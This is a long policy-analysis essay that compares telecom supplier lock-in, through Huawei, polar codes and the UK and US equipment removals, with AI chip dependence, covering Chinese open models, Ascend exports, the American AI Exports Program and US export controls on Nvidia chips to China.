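The receiver can work out *a* only if both arrive, which happens a quarter of the time. If it already knows *a*, it can work out *b* when either arrives, which happens three quarters of the time. This turns two equally poor positions into a worse one and a better one. Repeating it on longer blocks makes some positions almost certain to get through and others almost useless. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fills the bad ones with zeros that the receiver expects. This can reach the highest possible rate on an important class of channels, as Austin explains in *Transmitting Data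 with Polar Codes*.

In Lisbon in October 2016, companies backed rival proposals. Huawei and more than 20 others, mostly Chinese and Taiwanese, wanted polar codes for data. Deutsche Telekom and the Canadian operators Bell and Telus signed the same proposal. Ericsson, Orange, LG, Sony and others set out the risks of polar codes in 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). No commercial polar decoder existed, and they doubted that one could be fast and flexible without using too much chip area and energy.

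At the Lisbon meeting, engineers chose LDPC for large blocks of data. A month later in Reno, Nevada, they chose LDPC for small blocks too, and polar codes for control signals, the short messages that tell a phone, for example, when to transmit. 3GPP works by consensus, though people usually call the Reno decision a vote. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), written by analysts who attended the Reno meeting, describes "an agreement of sorts".

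Both camps gained patents that every maker of 5G phones needs to license. Owners of such patents promise to license them to everyone on fair terms, which limits the income. In 2021 Huawei announced a cap of $2.50 per 5G phone for all its patents of this kind, including those on polar codes. In 2022 it earned about $560 million from patent licences, less than 1% of its revenue. The prestige was probably worth more to the company. At a ceremony in 2018, it gave Arikan a special award and honoured more than 100 of its own scientists and engineers working on standards and basic research (Huawei, 2018).

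Chinese companies held about as many leading posts at 3GPP as their share of its membership would suggest, although some people saw such influence as Chinese control. One witness told the inquiry behind the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) that China monopolised the 5G standards bodies, and cited a newspaper's count that Chinese companies held 10 of the 57 leading posts at 3GPP, or 18%. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the same inquiry that 113 of 3GPP's 690 members, or 16%, were Chinese organisations.

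Polar codes did not tie any operator to Huawei. The specification is public and the patents are available to all, so Ericsson and Nokia sell base stations that use polar codes. An operator that removes all its Huawei equipment still uses the codes. DeepSeek's choice of number formats was similar, since formats that suited upcoming Chinese chips also ran on Nvidia's.

### Why early 5G favoured the 4G supplier

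The tie to Huawei came from how operators built their first 5G networks. In these "non-standalone" networks, a phone keeps its 4G connection and adds 5G alongside it. Howard Watson, BT's technology chief, told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2020) that a phone moving between 3G and 4G uses one or the other, but a 5G phone combines 4G and 5G signals, so "we need the same vendor for the two technologies." Huawei supplied about two thirds of BT's 4G radio network, so most of BT's early 5G equipment came from Huawei too. Scott Petty, Vodafone's technology chief in Britain, said the same applied to the 2G and 3G equipment at each site.

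Engineers could loosen this tie. Nokia developed a way to run its 5G on top of any maker's 4G, according to The Mobile Network's *Nokia lays down 5G LTE multi vendor fix*. Without such a method, an operator had to do a lot of engineering to connect two makers' equipment or replace the 4G layer.

Operators also had little choice inside the base station. Its radios connect to a baseband unit, the computer that processes their signals. Light Reading reported that Mavenir, which sells a more open alternative, argued that gaps in the specification for this connection forced operators to buy both parts from one maker. *Basic Architecture*, a chapter in the textbook *5G Mobile Networks*, describes a wider pattern in which operators have historically bought each subsystem as a proprietary product from a single company, even though 3GPP specifies every element in an open standard.

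Many of these customers chose Huawei for its price and quality. A witness told the Defence Committee that Chinese subsidies let Huawei sell at a "ridiculously low price point," which Huawei disputed. Watson credited the company with real innovation in radio technology.

### What it costs to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided to limit Huawei to 35% of the outer part of 5G networks and to keep it out of the core, the central systems that manage traffic. That May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's cyber security experts concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain and that they could no longer vouch for its equipment. On 14 July the UK government announced in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* that operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after 2020 and remove what they had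 by the end of 2027.

BT had already estimated that meeting the 35% limit would cost £500 million. Watson said that full removal by 2027 would cost no more than that, because mobile equipment lasts seven or eight years and BT would have replaced much of it by then anyway. The government expected the 5G rollout to be delayed by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

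BT and Vodafone both warned that removing Huawei equipment by 2023 would cause serious outages. Petty said that adding 5G to a mast takes it out of service for a day or two, but replacing everything takes two to three weeks. About 6,000 of Vodafone's 18,000 sites had Huawei equipment. At two and a half weeks each, about 40 would be out of service at any time on a schedule ending in 2027, and about 100 on a three-year schedule. Both figures are under 1% of Vodafone's sites, so the average does not suggest a national blackout. BT, which issued the starkest warnings, had more Huawei equipment, much of it in cities, where outages would affect more people. Both companies also had an interest in a late deadline.

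Petty said that only Ericsson and Nokia could supply replacements in Britain at scale, because Samsung lacked equipment for the 2G and 3G networks that operators still ran. In 2021 a parliamentary committee warned that relying on two suppliers put the network's resilience at risk (SCL, *UK’s reliance on two vendors poses risks to 5G network resilience*, 2021).

The UK government made the removal legally binding in October 2022. Its notice, *Huawei legal notices issued*, explains that a few operators got longer to meet two interim deadlines because the pandemic and supply problems could otherwise have led to outages. BT still missed the December 2023 deadline for its core but said it remained on track for 2027, according to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*. Outsiders cannot easily check progress since then. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, states in its reply to a *Freedom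 of Information request* (2026) that it reports on operators' progress to the minister but does not hold the findings on whether they have complied.

A 2020 US law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse smaller operators for replacing equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The approved cost estimates totaled $4.98 billion, but Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion. The FCC could therefore offer operators only about 39.5% of their approved costs (FCC, 2026). In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which it repaid in September 2026 after a radio spectrum auction.

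Most operators had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June they had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) put the figure at 13 in December, so the extra money probably helped. Most of the unfinished projects received extensions. In their latest updates, about 35% of operators reported trouble getting replacement equipment, and about 15% reported a shortage of workers.

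These operators left Huawei because their governments told them to, so the sums show how much switching cost, but not whether the operators had wanted to leave earlier and could not.

The Chinese government put pressure on Britain. The Defence Committee lists reported warnings that Chinese companies might abandon plans for nuclear power stations and a railway, and that British companies such as BP and Jaguar Land Rover could suffer in China. These threats relied on Britain's other economic ties with China, not on switching off Huawei's equipment. Watson said that if China ordered Huawei to leave, BT could run its equipment without the company because a third party held a copy of the software in escrow. Only the American government cut off a supply in this dispute, and its target was Huawei.

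### Masts and AI servers

| Mechanism | Mobile networks | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | A formal one, from 3GPP | None for the whole stack; PyTorch and CUDA spread through habit |
| Patents | Owners promise to license essential ones to everyone | No such promise; software licences matter more |
| Interoperability duties | Any phone must work with any network, but parts of a base station need not fit a rival's | None; Nvidia's licence restricts some kinds of translation |
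| Equipment life | Seven or eight years | Cloud companies usually write servers off over five or six |
| Remote maintenance | Some operators let the supplier run the network; BT and Vodafone ran their own | Owners can run installed chips themselves but need new kernels for new models |
| Changing supplier in steps | Site by site, replacing 4G and 5G together | Server by server or rack by rack when serving a model; very hard within one training run |

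The comparison supports the lock-in claim in one important way, since an open standard did not stop operators from becoming tied to the closed products underneath it. An open-weight model can likewise depend on closed kernels. AI also has fewer safeguards, because nobody requires chipmakers to follow a common specification or license their libraries to rivals.

AI buyers are also more exposed than mobile operators because they need more frequent updates. A mobile network can do the same job for years with little new software, but companies that use AI often want a new model every few months, and each new design may need new kernels. If a supplier stopped providing them, the chips would keep running the old models but would gradually become less useful. Open-source kernels reduce this risk if someone outside the supplier can maintain them.

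AI buyers can change suppliers more gradually than telecom operators can. A phone has to work with every mast it passes, but one AI server does not have to work with the next. A company that serves V4 on Nvidia chips can buy its next rack from Huawei or AMD, send it a tenth of the traffic, and move that traffic back if the new chips perform poorly. BT could not simply add another maker's 5G to its Huawei masts. Each step of a switch is getting larger in AI, though, because the fastest systems now come as whole racks or, from Huawei, groups of racks.

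The closest AI equivalent to the link between 4G and 5G is a service that runs prefill on one set of chips and decode on another. The first set must pass its KV cache to the second in a layout both can use. A company using Nvidia chips for prefill and Ascend chips for decode would need software to convert the cache between their layouts. As with Nokia's 5G overlay, one team can write that software for many users.

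Replacing 6,000 masts costs roughly 6,000 times as much as replacing one, because each needs its own crew, often its own crane, and weeks out of service. Porting V4 to another chip, however, costs about the same for one server as for 10,000. A company still has to buy new chips for every server, but if it waits until the old ones wear out, it would have had to buy replacements anyway, as BT found with its masts.

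### Huang's version of the precedent

Huang did not say which policies had pushed American companies out of telecoms. The limits on selling to China that he and Patel were arguing about are an unlikely cause. Lucent, the largest American maker, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola agreed to sell most of its network business to a joint venture of Nokia and Siemens in 2010. *The Huawei Moment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the causes are debated but that antitrust pressure is generally thought to be one of them. A witness told the Defence Committee that American policymakers had focused on software and welcomed cheap manufacturing in China. Domestic antitrust and industrial policy may well have contributed.

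Patel did not answer the telecom comparison directly. He had pointed instead to cars and phones, saying that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years and Chinese companies still came to dominate both markets. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to replace than cars, and gave the x86 and Arm processor families as examples.

Patel's other argument applies better to telecoms. He said that Chinese chips sold abroad would compete with American chips made by much more advanced processes, so a model would have to suit the Chinese chips extremely well to make up the difference. Huawei's radio equipment never had that handicap, and operators could buy it because it was good and cheap, before any question of standards or dependence arose. Huang answered that chip design, networking and software matter more than the manufacturing process. DeepSeek's own tests partly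 support him, since the Ascend 950DT did better against Nvidia's B200 than its specifications suggest, though it was still far slower.

Huang also warned that the world could split into two ecosystems, with open models running only on foreign technology. Petty feared a similar split in mobile networks. He said 4G was the first generation in which the whole world used the same technology, and that the larger market made phones and equipment cheaper. A split in AI would probably do less harm, because the chips already have separate software and developers can write a model once in PyTorch for all of them. Engineers would still have to tune each important model at least twice.

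Huang is right that the United States now relies on foreign companies for its mobile networks. With Huawei excluded, American operators depend on Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, as Light Reading reported. Those companies are based in Sweden, Finland and South Korea, all American allies, so this dependence has not given a hostile government a way to pressure Washington.

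## Whether a popular model makes other countries depend on its chip supplier

A company that adopts a Chinese AI model has not yet chosen a chip and may never choose one, whereas Britain's mobile operators chose Huawei as a supplier when they bought its base stations. The lock-in claim therefore holds only if the spread of models such as DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen leads buyers to Huawei's Ascend chips.

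### Who picks the chip

For example, a bank in Nairobi that wants V4 to answer its customers' questions could use a foreign service, rent servers from a local cloud company, or run the model on its own machines.

If the bank uses DeepSeek's own service, it sends each question to China and pays by the token. DeepSeek picks the chip, and the bank may never learn which one. According to Ríos and colleagues, DeepSeek charges far less than comparable services in the United States, and at V4's release it reportedly ran the model on Huawei's Ascend 950, so the bank would be using Huawei's hardware without buying any. To leave, the bank can send its questions to another company that serves the same weights, which usually means changing an address and a key in its software. It should test the new service first, because quality can vary widely between companies. Ríos and colleagues cite a comparison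 by Epoch AI in which the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from about 0% to 85% on the science questions in GPQA, depending on which company served it. While the bank uses DeepSeek's service, it depends on DeepSeek and its customers' data go to China, but neither problem comes from the chip.

When a bank uses a local cloud, the cloud company picks the chips and the bank chooses among whatever the company has installed. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in African markets, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. If those services run on Ascend, they are the most plausible way for a popular model to bring customers to Huawei's hardware, because the bank wants the model and accepts the chips it runs on. The bank can leave when its contract ends and take the weights with it, though it would also have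 to move its data and applications. The cloud company bears the cost of changing chips. If one company runs most of a country's servers on one supplier's chips, its customers are exposed to that supplier even though they have no contract with it.

If the bank runs the model on its own machines, it downloads the weights and picks the chip itself. It can use GPUs it already owns, and Ríos and colleagues point out that a MacBook is enough for smaller models. Lock-in can begin only after the bank has bought Ascend servers, trained its staff on them and perhaps written Ascend-only code. V4's fit to Ascend gives the bank little reason to buy those servers, since the model also runs on AMD and Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's are faster. The bank could still choose Ascend for its price and availability.

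### Where people use Chinese models

Estimates of how far Chinese models have spread vary widely, mainly because each covers a different group of users. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, counted visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot sites. Monthly visits rose from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025, when American sites received about 93% of visits and Chinese sites received roughly 570 million. The study also found that visits to Chinese models once rose by 460% in two months, and that DeepSeek's rise did not draw visitors from other Chinese models.

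*US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, points out that web visits don't count people who download a model and run it elsewhere. For open-weight models, such use could be a large part of the total.

Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to many models, are much higher. According to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% within months. Lv (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* that five of the nine most used models on OpenRouter in March 2026 were Chinese, including the top four. These figures describe the customers of one marketplace, though headlines often treat them as shares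 of world use. Those customers are mostly developers comparing models and prices, so they are probably more willing than most people to try a cheap Chinese model.

Developers in other countries build on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme is basing its flagship model on Qwen, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, and cites an Andreessen Horowitz partner who said a significant share of American start-ups were building on Chinese open models. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* calls such models "unavoidable" in the global market.

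None of these studies links a model's popularity to chip purchases or records which chips produced the answers. Ríos and colleagues found that companies disclose the hardware they serve models on as rarely as the hardware they train them on. The indirect evidence doesn't favour a strong link. American start-ups that build on Qwen mostly rent from American clouds, which offer Nvidia's chips and their own. In October 2025, Hugging Face described Chinese chips serving Chinese models inside China and considered their spread abroad "yet to be decided." Wang and Siler-Evans mainly examined price, language skills and government diplomacy as explanations for adoption, all of which can attract users whatever the chip.

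### Ascend chips abroad

In 2025, while Chinese models were spreading quickly, Huawei struggled to sell even small numbers of Ascend chips abroad. In May a Malaysian deputy minister spoke of a national project using them, but her office then retracted the remarks. Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering its older Ascend 910B chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Thailand, in quantities in the low thousands. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East*, it had signed no contracts and was keeping the better 910C for Chinese companies. Huawei had also pursued a deal for about 3,000 chips in Malaysia. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* reported that potential UAE customers,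 including an AI university, had shown no interest, while Saudi Arabia's data authority seemed more receptive. CIO Tech Outlook's *Huawei Targets AI Chip Deals in Emerging ME, SEA Markets Now* reported that Huawei sold remote access to its large CloudMatrix384 system because supply limits prevented it from exporting the system.

Buyers had good reasons to hesitate that had little to do with models. Huawei acknowledged that its chips were at least a generation behind Nvidia's. Bruegel cites estimates that Huawei's systems need two to four times as much electricity for the same output, which matters less in the Gulf than in countries where power is expensive. The US Commerce Department also warned companies in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

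All of this predates the Ascend 950 and DeepSeek's kernels for it. These improve Huawei's offer but don't increase chip production, which was the tighter limit. Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips in 2024, according to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from the Berlin research institute MERICS. That year, Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American rules, in China alone. Huawei gets priority on the advanced production lines of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and up to 70% of their capacity. But other Chinese designers compete for the rest, and high-bandwidth memory was also scarce.

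Huawei planned to expand quickly. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* passes on a Bloomberg report of about 600,000 910C chips for 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. A 910C contains two dies, so the larger figure corresponds to at most 800,000 such chips. Each has a peak of about 780 TFLOP/s in BF16, and an Nvidia Blackwell chip has 2,500:

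800,000 × 780 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 250,000 Blackwell chips

Huawei's planned output for the year would match about 250,000 Blackwell chips in peak compute. In November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar, a small country, import up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028.

Chinese buyers are ready to buy all the chips Huawei can make. Bruegel describes China as a captive market for Huawei, created by American restrictions and by Chinese subsidies and purchasing preferences. Even DeepSeek, which works closely with Huawei, was short of Ascend chips when it released V4. Unless Huawei's output outgrows Chinese demand, any chips it exports will leave fewer for Chinese companies.

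Scarcity limits Huawei's share of the world market more than its ability to supply a single country. DeepSeek measured 8,400 tokens per second on an Ascend 950DT with 64 users. At that speed, 3,000 chips, the number Huawei discussed for Malaysia, would generate about 2.2 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 60,000 for each of Malaysia's 35 million people. Long prompts and low demand at night would reduce that figure a great deal, and the chips in the Malaysian talks would have been slower. Even so, the Chinese government could decide to equip a few friendly countries while companies in China were still waiting for chips.

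### Bundles of chips, models and software

Governments can try to create a link between models and chips where none exists by promoting the two together. President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October. According to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the program's stated aims are to advance American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Companies form consortia to offer "full-stack" packages, which American diplomats present to foreign buyers.

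The programme started slowly, with delays and some confusion in March 2026, shortly before applications opened (Axios, *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase*, 2026). By July the department had 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion*, 2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia. By then it was calling the programme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

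The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each of these consortia to cover five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States, though it can approve a package that falls short. A foreign company may supply the main hardware or the models only in exceptional cases and only for its home country, so a package for France might include a French model.

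The conditions on models are stricter. The call rules out any package that includes a Chinese developer's model, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, even if the model is open-weight and an American company would install and support it. But nothing in the call stops a buyer from downloading one of these models later and running it on the same chips.

The call requires much more of the sellers than of the buyer. A consortium must be able to deliver all five layers, but a sale may include only some of them. The call doesn't require buyers to promise that they will avoid Chinese chips, though individual sales contracts could. Consortia get help from American diplomats, faster licence reviews and priority referrals for federal loans, but a place on the list doesn't guarantee an export licence or financing. On 30 November the department was due to start taking applications for single deals, which don't need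 to include the full stack.

Salesforce, an American software company, sells AI agents that run on its own cloud platform and use both its own and other companies' models. A foreign ministry that adopted them would build its daily work around Salesforce's applications and would never deal with the chips. Changing suppliers would be hard, mainly because of the applications.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as a foreign policy tool and warned against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If industry would have pursued most of the deals anyway, the programme adds little to the dependence that ordinary sales would create.

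Export licences are more binding, because they set conditions on the chips themselves. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* (November 2025) approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement covering up to 100,000 chips for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The agreement sets rules for physical and remote access and requires operators to check who their customers are, and American officials will monitor compliance. It does not mention which models the chips may run.

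China promotes its technology abroad less formally. Under the Digital Silk Road, which began in 2015, Chinese companies have built telecom networks and data centres in other countries, often with loans from state banks. Huawei could supply almost all of an AI bundle itself, because it makes chips and their software and runs a cloud, and it could add DeepSeek's weights for free. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. Better and cheaper models could help Chinese factories even if Huawei exported no chips.

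### What a supplier's government could withhold

A government that wanted to put pressure on a country through its AI supplier could interrupt several things, with very different effects.

| What stops | Effect on an existing user | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | The service ends at once | Another cloud, if the user kept copies of its data and weights |
| New chips | Installed servers keep running, but the user cannot expand or replace them | Another supplier's chips, after porting |
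| Spare parts | Capacity shrinks as parts fail | Stocks, second-hand parts |
| Software updates | Current models keep working, but new ones may run slowly or not at all | Open-source kernels, if someone maintains them |
| Licences for closed software | The user loses the legal right to run it, and perhaps the ability | Open alternatives |
| Publication of new open weights | Models the user has already downloaded keep working | Another developer's models |

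Cutting off cloud access is the fastest way to apply pressure. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned oil refiner in India, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Cutting off chip supplies works more slowly. If chips failed permanently at a constant rate and lasted five years on average, a data centre with 1,000 chips and no replacements would lose about 180 in the first year. Its owner would have time to look for another supplier, but might not find one with chips to sell.

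By publishing weights, Chinese developers give up most of their ability to cut anyone off, because any cloud company in the world can serve the same model. Much of the Qwen model family was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is irrevocable, and downloaded copies would keep working even if the licence could be revoked. The Chinese government could still order companies to stop publishing new models, and users would then fall behind over the following months.

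Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) when a government can turn a network like this against others. Network effects concentrate many economic networks around a few hubs. A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it (their "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off from it (their "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funds after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

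The theory sets three conditions: the network must have a hub that others cannot easily avoid, the hub must be within the government's legal reach, and the government must have laws and agencies that allow it to act.

The United States meets all three for AI chips. Nvidia, the hub, is an American company, and the Commerce Department can demand a licence for each export. The department tightened its controls on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the department sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. Sales to companies with American parents are exempt if exporters report them. The requirement also covers related software and technology, according to Morrison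 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The same rule restricts chip exports to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The operators have to investigate who owns their customers, which could let American officials see who is using the chips, much like the panopticon effect. The bureau also listed possible penalties for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements. The rule's stated purpose is to keep computing power from China, but the five countries bear part of the burden.

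China meets two of the conditions. It has legal authority over Huawei, and it has an export licensing system, which it used in 2025 to restrict rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. But Huawei isn't a hub outside China. A threat to stop selling Huawei's Ascend chips would have little effect on a country that has none, and even a country with a few thousand could probably replace them.

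A hub also loses power when its owner uses it as leverage too often, because users start to pay for alternatives they would otherwise have ignored. Much of the demand for Ascend chips inside China arose this way.

### Countries with no stack of their own

A model's origin has little bearing on a country's dependence on chips, as Singapore shows. Its national programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese model, yet since November its companies have needed Washington's permission to import the most advanced American chips. If Singapore lost access to those chips, it could still run Qwen on whatever others it could buy. Stanford researchers, in work summarised by The Decoder, argue that "good enough" Chinese models could reduce the world's dependence on American companies that sell access to closed models. They think that for users with little money, reliable and affordable access may matter more than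 small differences in quality.

A rival supplier can help a country bargain even if the country never buys from it. In July 2025 the Commerce Department had not yet approved chip shipments for deals that President Trump announced in the Gulf in May. Officials who supported those deals saw Huawei's sales efforts as another reason to go ahead, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The department approved shipments to the UAE and Saudi Arabia that November. Huawei's offers were probably only one of several reasons, since the Gulf states also promised large investments in the United States.

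Most countries cannot build a complete AI stack. MERICS describes China as arguably the first to try. China's state semiconductor investment fund has had three phases since 2014, of 139, 204 and 340 billion yuan, or about $95 billion in all, excluding local subsidies and companies' own spending. In 2025, MERICS concluded that China still relied on foreign AI chips.

Europe is richer than most countries without their own AI stack, but it is missing the same layers. Bruegel finds that Europe has no globally significant AI chip designer and no software like CUDA or CANN. These gaps reinforce each other because chip designers and compiler writers improve their work by sharing problems. A region that designs few chips will therefore struggle to build the software for them. Bruegel argues that most of the profit in AI hardware goes to the companies that control both the chips and the software.

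Europe has one strong position of its own, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives Europe something like a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense, but it would be awkward to use against the United States. Chip factories would keep running the machines they already have, and a long interruption in deliveries would reduce the supply of chips that European companies buy.

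Bruegel suggests public investment to narrow Europe's gap in computing power, along with open-source software and specialisation in fields such as AI for cars and climate modelling. It leaves open whether this would make Europe independent or only less dependent. Ríos and colleagues note that Mistral, the French developer, reportedly uses Nvidia hardware through the American cloud company CoreWeave. A European company that replaced an American chatbot with a Mistral model would rely less on American model developers, but it would probably still use American chips.

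## The dispute over selling American chips to China

China has already lost access to a foreign chip supplier, which is still only a risk for most countries. When the American government began restricting sales of advanced chips in October 2022, Chinese AI developers relied mostly on Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software. Their response has been the best test so far of how strongly a software platform locks in its users once they can no longer freely buy the hardware.

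### Four years of controls

The first rule blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100 because they exceeded limits on both compute and link speed. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on links and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's peak speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H800 does about 990 TFLOP/s in BF16, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, which is above the main limit of 4,800.

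Nvidia then designed the H20, which does only 148 TFLOP/s and has a TPP of about 2,400. But the H20 was still good at serving models because its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text.

| Date | American decision | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocks the A100 and H100 | Companies buy the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Blocks the A800 and H800 | Companies buy the H20 |
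| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | Companies turn to stockpiles and Chinese chips |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | Officials urge companies to avoid it |
| September–November 2025 | | Regulators tell companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip; state-funded data centres must use Chinese ones |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows the H200, case by case | Officials restrict imports |
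| November 2026 | Restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Large H200 imports still lack approval |

The American government openly used the H20 as a bargaining tool. When it promised in July 2025 to license the chip again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said on CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack." Within weeks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark had offended senior Chinese leaders.

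The H200 is a much better chip, with the same compute as the H100 and more memory. According to a Reuters report, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The United States also collects a 25% tariff on the chips, because they have to enter the country on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China.

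This time the Chinese government held up the sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for serving models. This division matches the technical difficulty, since training is much harder to move to Ascend than serving. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the power to run them.

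If Reuters' sources are right that 600,000 H200s were stockpiled in Hong Kong, the Chinese government was holding back nearly as much compute as Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, could produce in a year. At about 990 TFLOP/s each, those H200s have a combined peak of about 590 million TFLOP/s. The most Huawei planned to make in 2026, the equivalent of 800,000 Ascend 910C chips, comes to about 620 million TFLOP/s.

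On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the previous quarter. Two days later the American rule on overseas data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies took effect. It applies when a data centre supplies such companies with chips whose combined total processing performance (TPP) is more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. A Blackwell chip has a TPP of about 40,000, so the threshold is about 300 of them, or a little over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

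### From 95% to zero

In October 2025 Huang said at an investor event in New York that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. This is now commonly cited as the effect of the controls on Nvidia. In May he had said the share had fallen from 95% to 50%, so by his figures Nvidia lost nearly half the market while it could still sell weakened chips, and the rest within a few months.

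Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, quote a less extreme estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Both figures can be roughly right, because Wang's covers the whole year, including the months when Nvidia could sell the H20, while Huang was probably describing new sales of data-centre chips that October. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported that Huawei and other Chinese companies had overtaken Nvidia in China by June 2026.

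Nvidia's sales to China have since risen from zero, with $2.4 billion of licensed chips making up about 2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's total revenue from China was about $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The cards run CUDA, so a company that can't buy an H200 may still write and test its code on Nvidia's platform.

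### The argument for selling

Huang's case for selling chips to China begins with developers. He told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that the country contributes more open-source software and open models than any other. If those developers use CUDA, they find its faults and publish kernels for it, and their models run best on Nvidia chips wherever people download them. DeepSeek, for example, published kernel libraries that any American company could use for free.

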